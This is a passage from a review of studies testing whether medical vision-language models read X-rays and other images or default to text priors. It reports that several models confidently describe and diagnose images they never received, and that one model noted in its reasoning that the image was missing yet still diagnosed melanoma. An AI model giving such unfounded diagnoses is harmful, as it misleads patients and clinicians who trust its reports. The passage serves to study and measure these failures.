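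The errors also seem to come from the text. When misleading text changed a model's correct answer, 75% of the new answers matched the finding that the text suggested. Lee and colleagues also tried misleading images, such as another patient's earlier X-ray or an arrow that pointed to the wrong place. These changed many correct answers too, but only 18% of the new answers matched the misleading finding.

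Restrepo and colleagues found an even stronger reliance on text when models had to classify X-rays as normal or abnormal. They used 1,000 cases from MIMIC-CXR, half of them normal. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were each right 83% of the time when given the X-ray and text from the patient's record, and they scored the same with the text alone. With the X-ray alone, they scored 67% and 68%. When the researchers replaced the text with that of a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, accuracy dropped to 18% and 17%. A model that ignored the X-ray would score about 17% after the swap, because the text would then point to the wrong diagnosis in 83% of cases. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

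Text mostly unrelated to the chest lowered accuracy less, and the drop varied by model. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five made-up earlier reports, such as a brain scan or a knee X-ray. With all five, accuracy fell from 79% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 85% to 71% for MedGemma 1.5, but only from 86% to 84% for GPT-5 and from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. One of the reports was for an earlier chest X-ray and contradicted the current one. The researchers also made the reports normal whenever the current X-ray was abnormal, and vice versa. The reports added for a sick patient were therefore normal, which could encourage a false "normal" answer. Overall accuracy does not show how many of the new errors were false "normal" answers.

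### "No consolidation" as an answer option

Many studies give a model a list of possible answers, and the list can change the result even when the question stays the same. *Comparative Evaluation of Five Multimodal Large Language Models* reports that five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, identified 177 laboratory images of blood, urine and parasites more accurately when asked an open question than when given 20 possible diagnoses.

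A single badly chosen option can do more harm than a long list. In *CXR-ContraBench*, Fang, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked "Which of the following findings is present on this chest X-ray study?" about patients who had, for example, consolidation. The options were the true finding, its denial ("No consolidation") and another finding, such as atelectasis. They wrote 235 of these questions from CheXpert X-rays. For 210 of them, they also made a version without the denial, in which both wrong options were findings the patient did not have.

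| Model | Correct (235 questions) | Chose the denial | Correct with the denial (210 questions) | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31.5% | 153 | 30.0% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.2% | 153 | 30.0% | 46.2% |
| MedGemma-27B | 51.9% | 105 | 51.0% | 61.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 25 | 62.4% | 45.7% |

On the 235 questions, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the denial 65% of the time, even though the questions asked what was present. Both also chose it more than 62% of the time on a larger set of 135,754 questions. LLaVA-Med never chose it on the 235 questions, so the error depends on the model.

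Replacing the denial with a plausible finding nearly doubled MedGemma-4B's accuracy on the same X-rays and question. Qwen also improved, but only to 46%, compared with 33% for random guessing among three options. Its preference for the denial had hidden its weak ability to tell the findings apart. GPT-4o got worse, probably because it had seldom chosen the denial, so the new option made the question harder.

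The preference for denials resembles a default-normal answer, but it could also be a preference for a familiar phrase, since sentences like "no pneumothorax" are very common in the reports in public training collections. Fang, Ma and colleagues tried to test this by asking which finding was absent, counting "pneumothorax" as correct and "No pneumothorax" as an error. MedGemma-4B chose the denial in 351 of 507 cases. This result does not separate the two explanations, because "No pneumothorax" is a true statement about a patient without one. The model could have chosen it because it classified the finding as absent or merely because it favoured the phrase.

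Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the errors on the 235 questions about what was present, from 153 denials to 122 for MedGemma-4B and to 57 for Qwen. On the questions about what was absent, it raised LLaVA-Med's count from 42 to 446. The researchers also wrote a program that changes a model's answer from "No consolidation" to "Consolidation" whenever the question asks what is present. This raised MedGemma-4B's accuracy from 31.5% to 96.6% without using the X-ray. It works because every patient in the test had the finding in question. For a patient with clear lungs, the same replacement would report a disease the patient doesn't have.

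## Experiments that blank, swap or edit the image

A correct answer about an X-ray doesn't prove that the model used the X-ray, because the question alone may have been enough. Prompt experiments change only the text, but researchers can also keep the question and remove, swap or edit the image. If an answer stays the same once the evidence for it is gone, it probably came from something else, such as the prior that the question set up.

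Removing the image shows what a model answers from the text alone. Swapping in another patient's image shows whether the answer changes with the finding, and erasing only the lesion shows whether the answer depends on the lesion or on the rest of the image. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares the real image with a blank one, a version with shuffled pixels, a similar image from another case and no image at all, to measure how much of a model's accuracy comes from the image and how much from the text.

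### Swapping and masking chest X-rays

Lotfinia and colleagues, whose text-only model outscored two systems that received the X-rays, audited eight open-weight systems in June 2026. Five were VLMs, two were language models that received only the question, and one was a classifier that received only the image. Most of the 2,548 questions asked whether a named finding was present and required a one-word answer.

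The researchers replaced each X-ray twice, once with an X-ray from another patient who had the same label for the finding and once with one from a patient who had the opposite label. A perfect reader would keep every correct answer after the same-label swap and change every one after the opposite-label swap. The table shows how many of each system's correct answers changed.

| System | Same label | Opposite label | Difference |
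|---|---|---|---|
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% | 41.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% | 30.9 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% | 29.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% | 22.7 points |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% | 1.4 points |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

(Gemma's difference comes from slightly fewer cases than its two rates.)

Gemma, MedGemma and Qwen used the image, since their answers changed much more often when the label changed than when it stayed the same. But they kept about half of their correct answers even when the new X-ray contradicted those answers. Some of the kept answers may have come from a prior and others from misreading the new X-ray, and the two causes can't be distinguished by swapping images.

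LLaVA-Med and Mistral failed in opposite directions on the same questions. LLaVA-Med's answer was "yes" whenever it gave one, while Mistral answered "yes" to only 8.4% of the questions about a finding. Mistral's answers also changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when it changed, so it came close to answering "normal" by default. All the systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about CheXpert X-rays. The researchers ran a compressed release of Mistral and a converted copy of LLaVA-Med without checking either against the original, so these defaults may be specific to those versions.

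A model can also use the image for one finding and ignore it for another. After the opposite-label swap, the classifier and the three VLMs that used the image changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. Three of these four models changed only 2% to 6% of their correct answers about atelectasis.

For 452 of the questions, a radiologist had drawn a box around the finding. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the boxed area with a black rectangle, which changed 34% of MedGemma's correct answers, 30% of Gemma's and 18% of Qwen's. A rectangle of the same size in a matched position elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the box, changed 15%, 10% and 14%. Covering the finding therefore changed more answers than covering another area, though only slightly more for Qwen.

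Most correct answers stayed the same with the rectangle in place, but this is weaker evidence of a prior than it seems. Two radiologists who read 100 of the same masked X-rays changed only 38% and 13% of their correct answers, so a person can often still infer the finding from the rest of the image. The rectangles were also imperfect. Two radiologists rated 120 of them, and one judged that 58 covered the main location of the finding, while the other judged that 47 did.

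### Why a test of sick patients rewards "yes"

In all 452 of the questions with a box, the finding was present. On these, MedGemma-27B scored 91.8% from the text alone, 4.5 points more than Gemma-4-26B scored with the X-rays. It did so by answering "yes" to 92.6% of all the questions about a finding. If a model's answers are unrelated to the patient's condition, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = p × y + (1 − p) × (1 − y)

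where p is the share of questions for which the finding is present and y is the share the model answers with "yes". When every finding is present, p is 1 and the accuracy is simply y. In another block of 1,400 questions, 46% had the finding present. There the formula gives 0.464 × 0.926 + 0.536 × 0.074, or 47%, and the model scored 46.4%.

Such a test can also make a useless model look better than a doctor. On 80 X-rays that all showed the finding being asked about, three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%, while LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always saying "yes". On a balanced set of 200, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, and the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

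On the 1,976 questions that could not be answered without the image, the VLMs that used it did only slightly better than the text-only model. Balanced accuracy was 10 points higher for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 5 for MedGemma-1.5.

### Erasing the lesion

A swap changes everything about the picture, including the patient's build and any tubes or wires. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) describes edits meant to change only the finding. The researchers removed lesions from colonoscopy frames, chest X-rays, breast ultrasounds, and MRI and CT scans. They widened each expert-drawn lesion outline by five pixels, then used a program called LaMa to fill the area so that it blended with its surroundings. As a control, they used LaMa to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere and left the lesion intact.

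The control edit is there to catch models that react to signs of editing. The researchers counted a lesion as denied if the model said it was absent or referred the case to someone else because it could not decide. Their measure, the *evidence sensitivity gap*, is

gap = share denied after erasure − share denied after the control edit

A model that always gives the same answer has a gap of zero, as does one that answers "absent" whenever it detects an edit. A perfect model would have a gap of 1. Google's gemini-4-argon, for example, still reported the finding on 90 of 219 erased images. If it denied the finding on the other 129 (58.9%), it must also have denied about 26 of the 219 lesions that were still there (11.9%), because its gap was 0.470 (0.589 − 0.119).

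That was the largest gap among the nine commercial models that Gurram and colleagues tested in October and November 2026. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Lesion images correct | Erased lesions still reported | Finding reported on lesion-free images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-argon | 87.4% | 41.1% | 9.0% | 0.470 |
| claude-sonnet-5-5 | 87.0% | 48.4% | 16.7% | 0.402 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | 86.3% | 53.9% | 23.6% | 0.329 |
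| gpt-6-astra | 88.6% | 58.9% | 27.8% | 0.306 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 86.8% | 61.6% | 27.8% | 0.269 |

These five models were within 2.3 points of one another in accuracy on ordinary lesion images, but 20 points apart on images with the lesions erased.

The gaps were smallest on chest X-rays, ranging from −0.05 to 0.20 for gemini-4-argon, claude-opus-5-5 and gpt-6-astra, compared with 0.40 to 0.69 on colonoscopy frames. On another 36 chest X-rays with lesions, they were between 0 and 0.08. Erasing a small chest lesion therefore barely changed how often even some of the newest models reported it.

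When the researchers replaced 183 of the lesion images with a plain grey one, all nine models responded with a request for a better image every time, so the question alone did not cause these reports. Something in the edited picture must have prompted the "yes", perhaps the organ, an instrument or traces of the lesion.

Traces of the lesion left in the erased images explain part of the result. A radiologist and a gastroenterologist, who did not know which images had been edited, still saw the finding on 16 of 36 erased images. On the 20 they judged free of it, the nine models reported it 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%). So the effect does not depend on incomplete erasure, though the estimate is based on 20 images and one specialist for each type of image.

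When asked whether there was a polyp, the nine models reported an average of 27% of the erased polyps. When asked a general question, such as whether there was an abnormality, they reported 52%. The two sets of questions used different images, and "yes" to a general question may be correct if the image shows another problem. Even so, leaving out the target did not make these models more likely to answer "normal".

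### What different prompts changed

The standard prompt already included the instruction "Never report a finding you cannot see." Gurram and colleagues tried several alternatives on 150 cases. The cautionary version added a paragraph warning that the question might name an absent finding and that reporting it would be a serious error. In the plain version, they asked the model to look at the image and answer briefly, and removed the tools for enlarging the image and adjusting its contrast. Each cell gives the share of erased lesions still reported, followed by the gap.

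| Model | Standard | Cautionary | Plain | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-4-argon | 41% / 0.44 | 43% / 0.41 | 53% / 0.34 | 40% / 0.46 |
| claude-opus-5-5 | 54% / 0.34 | 44% / 0.38 | 38% / 0.41 | 52% / 0.40 |
| gpt-6-astra | 53% / 0.34 | 47% / 0.40 | 66% / 0.25 | 59% / 0.32 |

The warning helped two of the models a little and had no effect on gemini-4-argon. The plain prompt worked best for claude-opus-5-5 and worst for the other two. The models still reported at least 36% of the erased lesions under every wording.

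The researchers also tested 36 cases with an open-ended request, "Describe any abnormal findings in this image". The gap was between 0.31 and 0.36 for the three commercial models, much the same as with yes-or-no questions. MedScope-4B, a small model that the researchers had trained on erased and control-edited images, mentioned none of the erased lesions and only 47% of the real ones. It had been right on 85% of lesion images in the main set, which used yes-or-no questions. The sets differ, but such a drop would be expected if an open request lets a model leave out a finding.

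### A default created by training

MedScope-4B also shows how training can produce a default-normal answer for a single finding. It reported only 9.6% of the erased lesions in the main test, with a gap of 0.758. But when Gurram and colleagues tested it on X-rays of 100 new patients with a pneumothorax, it answered "absent" every time. The first stage of its training included only four images of the condition, and 80% of the few questions that named it had the answer "absent".

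The researchers then repeated the training with the same data and settings, but added X-rays of 150 patients with a pneumothorax and 150 without. The new model found 53 of the 100 pneumothoraces and raised false alarms on 5 of 100 healthy patients. The training data therefore had a direct effect, which label counts in public datasets could only suggest. The low number of false alarms also means that the extra images taught the model to recognise at least some pneumothoraces and did not just lower its threshold for reporting them.

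Scarce examples may not be the whole cause. Earlier training checkpoints of MedScope-4B detected 40% of 42 pneumothoraces at full resolution, so the last stage of training or the lower resolution of some test images may have contributed.

### Images unlike anything in training

Blank and edited images differ from the X-rays and photographs that models learn from, and a model may react to that difference. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" to 30.5% of the questions about a finding when it received no image, but to none when it received random noise. If both conditions revealed the same prior, the two figures should be close.

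A "no" to an unrelated image is also hard to interpret. The three VLMs that used the X-rays said "no" whenever they answered a question about noise or a photograph of a cat, but "no" is literally correct for a cat photograph because it doesn't show a pneumothorax. Gemma often refused to answer, saying there was "no chest" in the picture.

Swaps avoid this problem because every image is a real X-ray, and unedited pairs from the same patient avoid it too. Gurram and colleagues took 103 pairs of frames from colonoscopy videos, with a polyp in one frame of each pair and none marked in the other, and asked the same question about both. The gap, calculated as before, was 0.466 for gemini-4-argon, 0.447 for claude-opus-5-5 and 0.320 for gpt-6-astra. If editing had caused most of the errors, these gaps should have been much closer to 1. The models said there was no polyp in 29% to 36% of the frames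 that had one, and failed to rule one out in 21% to 32% of the frames with none marked.

Removing a single piece of evidence has similar effects outside medicine. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) blurred individual labels on scientific charts so that nobody could recover them from context. GPT-5.2 made up the missing content in 96% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro expressed uncertainty in 71%.

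### Answers about images that were never supplied

A user may forget to attach an image, or software may lose it before it reaches the model. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) define a mirage as a confident description of an image that the model never received. They sent 200 questions about images, with no image attached, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In more than 60% of cases on average, the models described the missing image without expressing doubt. Adding a standard instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

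Blank and mismatched images can produce mirages too. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 VLMs a set of inputs in which three quarters of the images were blank or unrelated to the question. The models answered when they should have declined on 57% to 75% of all inputs. The maximum possible was 75%, so even the model with the lowest rate answered about three quarters of the questions it should have declined.

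Gurram and colleagues told nine commercial models that they could request a better image, and the models always did so when shown a grey one. Those results seem to conflict with the ones above, but whether a model reports that something is missing appears to depend partly on whether the prompt gives it that option.

Mirages also show that some benchmarks are weak tests of whether a model uses the image. Without the images, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. Asadi and colleagues then trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. It beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on new questions from the same benchmark, so it must have inferred many answers from the wording of the questions.

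### Whether the imagined patient is healthy

VLMs do not always default to "normal" when they lack evidence. Asadi and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of missing medical image. "Normal" was among the most common diagnoses in the resulting mirages, but diseases were more common in total, including heart attacks and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

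In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) used almost the same request and added a sentence about the patient's age, sex and race. Vohra sent each version to three models 100 times. The table shows the most common diagnosis for some of the patients and how often the model gave it. "None" means the model never gave a diagnosis.

| Model and missing image | No description | White man, 32 | Black woman, 32 | White man, 65 |
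|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, chest X-ray | Pneumonia, 7% | Pneumothorax, 54% | Sarcoidosis, 77% | Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, 41% |
| GPT-5.4, brain MRI | Meningioma, 1% | Multiple sclerosis, 70% | Multiple sclerosis, 32% | Glioma, 63% |
| GPT-5.4, skin mole | Benign mole, 16% | Benign mole, 47% | Benign mole, 50% | Melanoma, 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, chest X-ray | None | None | Sarcoidosis, 13% | None |
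| Claude Opus 4.7, skin mole | None | Benign mole, 3% | None | Melanoma, 94% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, chest X-ray | Normal, 6% | None | Sarcoidosis, 3% | Normal, 1% |

(Sarcoidosis is an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. Meningiomas and gliomas are brain tumours.)

Across the combinations that Vohra tested, "normal" was the most common diagnosis only for Gemini on chest X-rays, where it made up at most 6% of responses. For skin, the most common answer was often a harmless mole, which is closer to "normal". A few words about the patient had a large effect. GPT-5.4 named a disease in only 11% of chest X-ray responses when given no description of the patient, but in at least 77% when told the patient was a 32-year-old Black man or woman.

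The effect could also depend on a single word. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94% of responses about the 65-year-old white man when the prompt used "skin mole", but refused every time when it used "skin lesion". GPT-5.4's leading diagnosis for a 65-year-old woman described as brown was a harmless growth with either word. In 62 of its 94 melanoma responses, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that the image was missing but gave the diagnosis anyway.

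Melanoma is more common in older white men and sarcoidosis in Black Americans, so the models may have learned real differences in prevalence. Vohra points out that the experiment can't distinguish this from bias. But prevalence would not justify a figure of 94%, since most moles on older white men are harmless.

Asking for a "final diagnosis" implies that there is something to diagnose, much like the requests that produced false alarms on real images. Other requests about missing images had different results. In an example from Asadi and colleagues, GPT-5 was asked to interpret a missing chest X-ray and say whether there were any abnormal findings. It described clear lungs and reported "No acute cardiopulmonary abnormality", almost word for word the most repeated sentence in the Indiana reports. When asked to look for signs of a stroke or of diabetic eye disease, Gemini models described those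 conditions. These are single examples from different models, so they illustrate the pattern but don't measure it.

The chest X-ray audit tested models on questions that name a finding, with no image. Mistral-Small-4-119B said "yes" to 1.6% of them, MedGemma-1.5-4B to 8.1%, Qwen3-VL-32B to 30.5% and MedGemma-27B to 92.6%. Gemma-4-26B declined to answer any. So the same text can produce a prior near "no" in one model and near "yes" in another, even within the MedGemma family.

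A single model can also lean either way. MedGemma-27B said "yes" to most of these questions without an image but leaned towards "normal" when Yang and colleagues gave it real X-rays. The tests differed in more than wording, but they rule out a fixed preference for "normal" in that model.

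## Measurements of confidence and internal signals in models that answer no

A written "no" doesn't show how close the model came to answering "yes". When a model's weights are public, researchers can examine the probability it gave each possible word and the internal numbers used to compute those probabilities. Kale and Bajwa examined both in November 2026, in the audit where two models found no pneumothoraces.

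### Seven findings, 6,048 questions

Kale and Bajwa drew their X-rays from ChestX-ray14 and gave every group of patients the same mix of cases. They combined two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two labels (present or absent) into 84 groups, with 72 X-rays in each. This produced 6,048 questions, with 432 positive and 432 negative X-rays for each finding.

The table shows the share of positive cases that each model detected.

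| Finding | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
| Enlarged heart | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Fluid around the lung | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Infiltration | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0% | 0% |

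The fifth model, MedVLM-R1, answered "yes" to only 83 of the 6,048 questions. HuatuoGPT and Qwen sometimes answered "yes", but some of those answers carried no information. HuatuoGPT detected 48% of atelectasis cases with a balanced accuracy of about 0.50, so it must have reported atelectasis on about 48% of the X-rays without it too.

Qwen's errors do not match how often the MIMIC-CXR reports affirm or deny a finding. The reports affirm atelectasis and fluid around the lung more often than they deny them, but Qwen found almost none of either. Its makers may have trained it on very different text, or its errors on these findings may have another cause.

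To measure how much the answers depended on the image, Kale and Bajwa compared the effect of their opposite-label swap with the effect of rotating, brightening and compressing the same X-ray very slightly. For the positive X-rays, their *grounding* score is the share of answers that changed after the swap minus the share that changed after the slight edits. It was 0.46 for Lingshu and 0.42 for MedGemma, but only 0.09 for HuatuoGPT and 0.08 for Qwen.

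All five models answered "no" on a plain grey image, including Lingshu, which detected most of the pneumothoraces. This is consistent with a low prior in each model, but "no" is also literally correct here, as it was for the cat photograph.

### Prompts, resolution and model size

The zero for pneumothorax could have come from the wording of the question, so Kale and Bajwa tried four formats: the standard question (answered with "Yes" or "No", then a brief explanation), a bare question, a demand for a one-word answer, and one that assigned the model a clinical role. They gave Qwen the 432 positive X-rays with each format, and it never answered "yes".

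HuatuoGPT was more sensitive to the format. The one-word format raised its detection rate for nodules to 79% and for fluid around the lung from 0.7% with the standard question to 69%. False alarms again rose by about as much. The model gives its answer first in both formats, so the instruction to explain must have influenced the answer before the model wrote any explanation. For pneumothorax, the one-word format raised detection only to 6%, and balanced accuracy stayed between 0.500 and 0.512 with all four formats.

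Kale and Bajwa also checked whether shrinking the X-rays to 512 by 512 pixels had erased the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). Qwen found none of 100 pneumothoraces at that size or at the full 1,024 by 1,024. Other diseases in the same image did not explain the misses either. On 210 X-rays where pneumothorax was the only label, Lingshu found 60% and MedGemma 35%, while HuatuoGPT and Qwen still found none. Those two models did answer "yes" when asked whether an image was a chest X-ray or showed ribs, so they default to "no" for particular findings, not for every question.

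A much larger Qwen model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B in a compressed version, did little better. It found 19 of the 432 pneumothoraces (4%), and its balanced accuracy of 0.516 implies about five false alarms. Size helped MedGemma more. The 4B model detected 38% and the 27B model 57%. MedGemma-27B had missed most abnormalities in the stress test by Yang and colleagues, but that test used different X-rays as well as prompts that asked for a general reading. All the models in the audit are open, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

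Kale and Bajwa repeated the pneumothorax test on SIIM-ACR, which has radiologists' outlines, because a program had labelled ChestX-ray14. Lingshu found 86% of the 432 pneumothorax cases and gave false alarms on 25% of the X-rays without pneumothorax. MedGemma found 47%, with 5% false alarms. MedVLM-R1, HuatuoGPT and Qwen found none.

Kale and Bajwa call SIIM-ACR an independent dataset, but *Leveraging anatomical constraints with uncertainty for pneumothorax segmentation* describes it as a subset of ChestX-ray14. Although the second test has better labels, its X-rays therefore come from the same source as the first test's, and some may appear in both.

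### Confidence from the "Yes" and "No" tokens

To calculate confidence, Kale and Bajwa took the 20 most probable first tokens of each answer and added up the probabilities of the different capitalisations of "Yes", then did the same for "No". They ignored all other tokens and calculated

P(Yes) = p_yes / (p_yes + p_no)

Suppose the versions of "Yes" have a total probability of 3%, those of "No" have 57%, and other words share the remaining 40%. P(Yes) is then 0.03 / 0.60, or 0.05. The model answers "no" with a confidence of 0.95, even though "No" has only 57% of the probability when the other words are included.

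Kale and Bajwa also calculated the *margin*, log p_yes − log p_no, which is zero when the two answers are equally likely and −2.94 in this example. Ranking all 864 pneumothorax questions by margin gives an AUROC (another name for AUC).

| Model | Average P(Yes), pneumothorax present | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Estimated accuracy at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
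| Lingshu-7B | 0.715 | 84.1% | 76.7% | 0.074 | 0.841 | 76% |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.368 | 99.2% | 66.3% | 0.329 | 0.795 | 72% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.253 | 75.9% | 50.0% | 0.259 | 0.641 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.026 | 97.6% | 50.0% | 0.476 | 0.586 | 56% |

(The last column is an estimate that assumes the scores for positive and negative cases form two bell curves of equal width. The AUROC then determines d′, and d′ determines the highest possible accuracy on a balanced set.)

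Qwen always answered "no", so its confidence on each X-ray was 1 − P(Yes). Its average confidence was 0.976, which means P(Yes) averaged 0.024 over all the X-rays. The average was 0.026 when a pneumothorax was present, which implies an average of about 0.022 when it was absent. Qwen therefore gave X-rays with a pneumothorax a slightly higher P(Yes), as a low prior predicts, but only by about 0.004. Its average P(Yes) on positive cases was lower for pneumothorax than for any other finding.

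Kale and Bajwa describe the two failing models as "confidently wrong", which fits Qwen better than HuatuoGPT. HuatuoGPT's average P(Yes) on positive cases was 0.253, so it gave "no" about three times the probability of "yes" and was much less confident than Qwen. MedGemma, which has no default answer, was even more confident than Qwen, but it split its near-certain answers between "yes" and "no".

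### What a linear probe found

Inside a VLM, every layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are the numbers in the hidden state. Training leaves the VLM unchanged and sets the weights and the constant b so that examples with one label score high and examples with the other score low.

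Kale and Bajwa trained probes to predict whether a pneumothorax was present, using the hidden state from which the model produces its answer. They tested each probe only on patients who were not in its training data. The table gives the AUC for the last layer. In the middle column, the only positive cases are the 92 X-rays without a visible chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out.

| Model | ChestX-ray14 | ChestX-ray14, no drain | SIIM-ACR |
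|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
| Lingshu-7B | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

Because the probes beat chance on both full datasets for all four models, Kale and Bajwa conclude that the finding is "represented internally but suppressed at the output".

The ChestX-ray14 results give little support for the suppression part of this claim. Qwen's margins ranked those cases slightly better than its probe did (AUROC 0.586 against 0.545), and so did HuatuoGPT's (0.641 against 0.613). The probes therefore found no information about pneumothorax that was missing from the output scores. The probes did much better on SIIM-ACR, but Kale and Bajwa do not give the margins' AUROC there, so the same comparison isn't possible.

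Kale and Bajwa also trained a probe at every layer. In Lingshu and MedGemma the signal was strongest in the late layers. In Qwen it was strongest at layer 1, with an AUC of 0.634, and then weakened. But picking the best of many layers favours those that scored well by chance, and when they chose the layer without using the test cases, the AUC fell to 0.578. That is within the margin of error of the last layer's 0.545 (0.507 to 0.583), so it is unclear whether Qwen loses information between the early and late layers.

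### The chest-drain problem

A probe can score well by detecting the treatment instead of the disease. Many of the pneumothorax X-rays in ChestX-ray14 show patients who already have a chest drain, which is often easier to see than the thin edge of a collapsed lung. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier classifier with an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. A drain was visible in 63% of the pneumothorax X-rays in their own test set from ChestX-ray14.

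When Kale and Bajwa removed the positive cases with drains, the AUC fell for every model, and for HuatuoGPT and Qwen it fell below 0.5. A probe that relied on drains could produce this result, because it would rank drain-free patients with a pneumothorax below patients with healthy lungs who had a drain for another reason. But the sample of 92 is small, and a model labelled the drains. Such labels can be poor; Pedersen and colleagues checked five X-rays that another automatic system had labelled drain-free and found drains in three.

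Kale and Bajwa also removed the part of each hidden state that best predicted a drain, which changed the AUC by at most 0.067. They take this as a sign that the probe does not depend mainly on drains. But Qwen's AUC was only 0.045 above chance, so a change of that size could have brought it down to chance. Information about a drain may also remain in other parts of the hidden state.

They rely most on SIIM-ACR because a radiologist's outline confirms that air is still present. But a patient can have both a pneumothorax and a drain, so a probe could still use the drain to detect the pneumothorax. A stronger test would compare patients with and without a pneumothorax who all have drains, or who all have none.

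### Information that is present but not used

Even a probe that detected only the pneumothorax would not show that the model uses this information. The probe learns its weights from the correct labels, and the model's later steps need not use the same combination of numbers. In this audit, probes could also detect the drain, with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.98, although the question was about something else. To show that a signal affects the answer, researchers would have to strengthen or weaken it inside the model and check whether the answer changes. Kale and Bajwa did not do this, and they acknowledge that their probes do not show that the model uses the information.

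A weak probe result doesn't prove the information is missing either. *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) lists five visual concepts that a VLM identified with at least 93% accuracy, while the best of three methods for reading its visual representations reached at most 67%. Three of the concepts concerned small parts of a person, such as the hair. The paper suggests that averaging over many image tokens diluted details the model could find. The probes on X-rays used a different hidden state, but they too may have missed information that a simple weighted sum can't extract.

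Counting tasks provide better evidence that a familiar answer can replace a correct one. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes using small neural networks as probes for images where the true count differs from the usual one. Qwen models gave the usual count in many cases. In 50% of these errors for a 3B model and 63% for a 7B model, a probe in a middle layer gave the true count a probability above one half before the usual count replaced it in later layers. These errors resemble the "five fingers" answers in the anatomy benchmark. They show that a model can extract the right answer and still give the typical one, but they don't show that this happens with pneumothorax.

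### A misplaced threshold or a weak signal

A badly placed threshold explains why Qwen and HuatuoGPT never answered "yes", but only part of their poor accuracy. On ChestX-ray14, the best possible threshold would raise Qwen's accuracy from 50% to about 56% and HuatuoGPT's to about 60%. Lingshu, which has the same architecture, reached 77%. Most of the difference therefore comes from how well the models' scores separate the two groups.

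The two problems also reinforce each other. Qwen's AUROC corresponds to a d′ of about 0.3. Under signal detection theory, a model with so little evidence and a prior of 25% would flag only about 3 of every 10,000 pneumothoraces if it always gave the more probable answer. A run of 432 misses could therefore occur without a separate mechanism that suppresses a clear signal.

A threshold problem could explain more of the low accuracy on SIIM-ACR. If the probes detected the pneumothorax and not the drain, their AUCs would allow accuracies of about 66% for Qwen and 68% for HuatuoGPT, but both models scored 50%. The most likely explanation is a weak signal combined with a threshold far too high for it, but how much each contributes is uncertain.

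Sparse wording can't be the whole cause, because all four formats named pneumothorax and Qwen missed every case with each one. But none of the formats supplied a history, a reference image or a description of the signs to look for, so the audit doesn't show whether these would help.

Training after the base model is built matters, since HuatuoGPT and Lingshu are both medical versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B but only Lingshu learned to detect pneumothorax. Lingshu's probe AUC on ChestX-ray14 was 0.786, compared with 0.545 for the original model, so its training was accompanied by a stronger internal signal as well as a better threshold. The comparison does not show which training examples were responsible, though in the lesion-erasing experiment a few hundred extra X-rays were enough to end a similar default.

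In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) compared two general models with their medical counterparts and found no consistent benefit from medical training. On brain tumours, MedGemma-4B had an F1 score of 83%, against 70% for its general counterpart, Gemma 3 4B. But LLaVA-Med scored 25%, against 66% for the general LLaVA.

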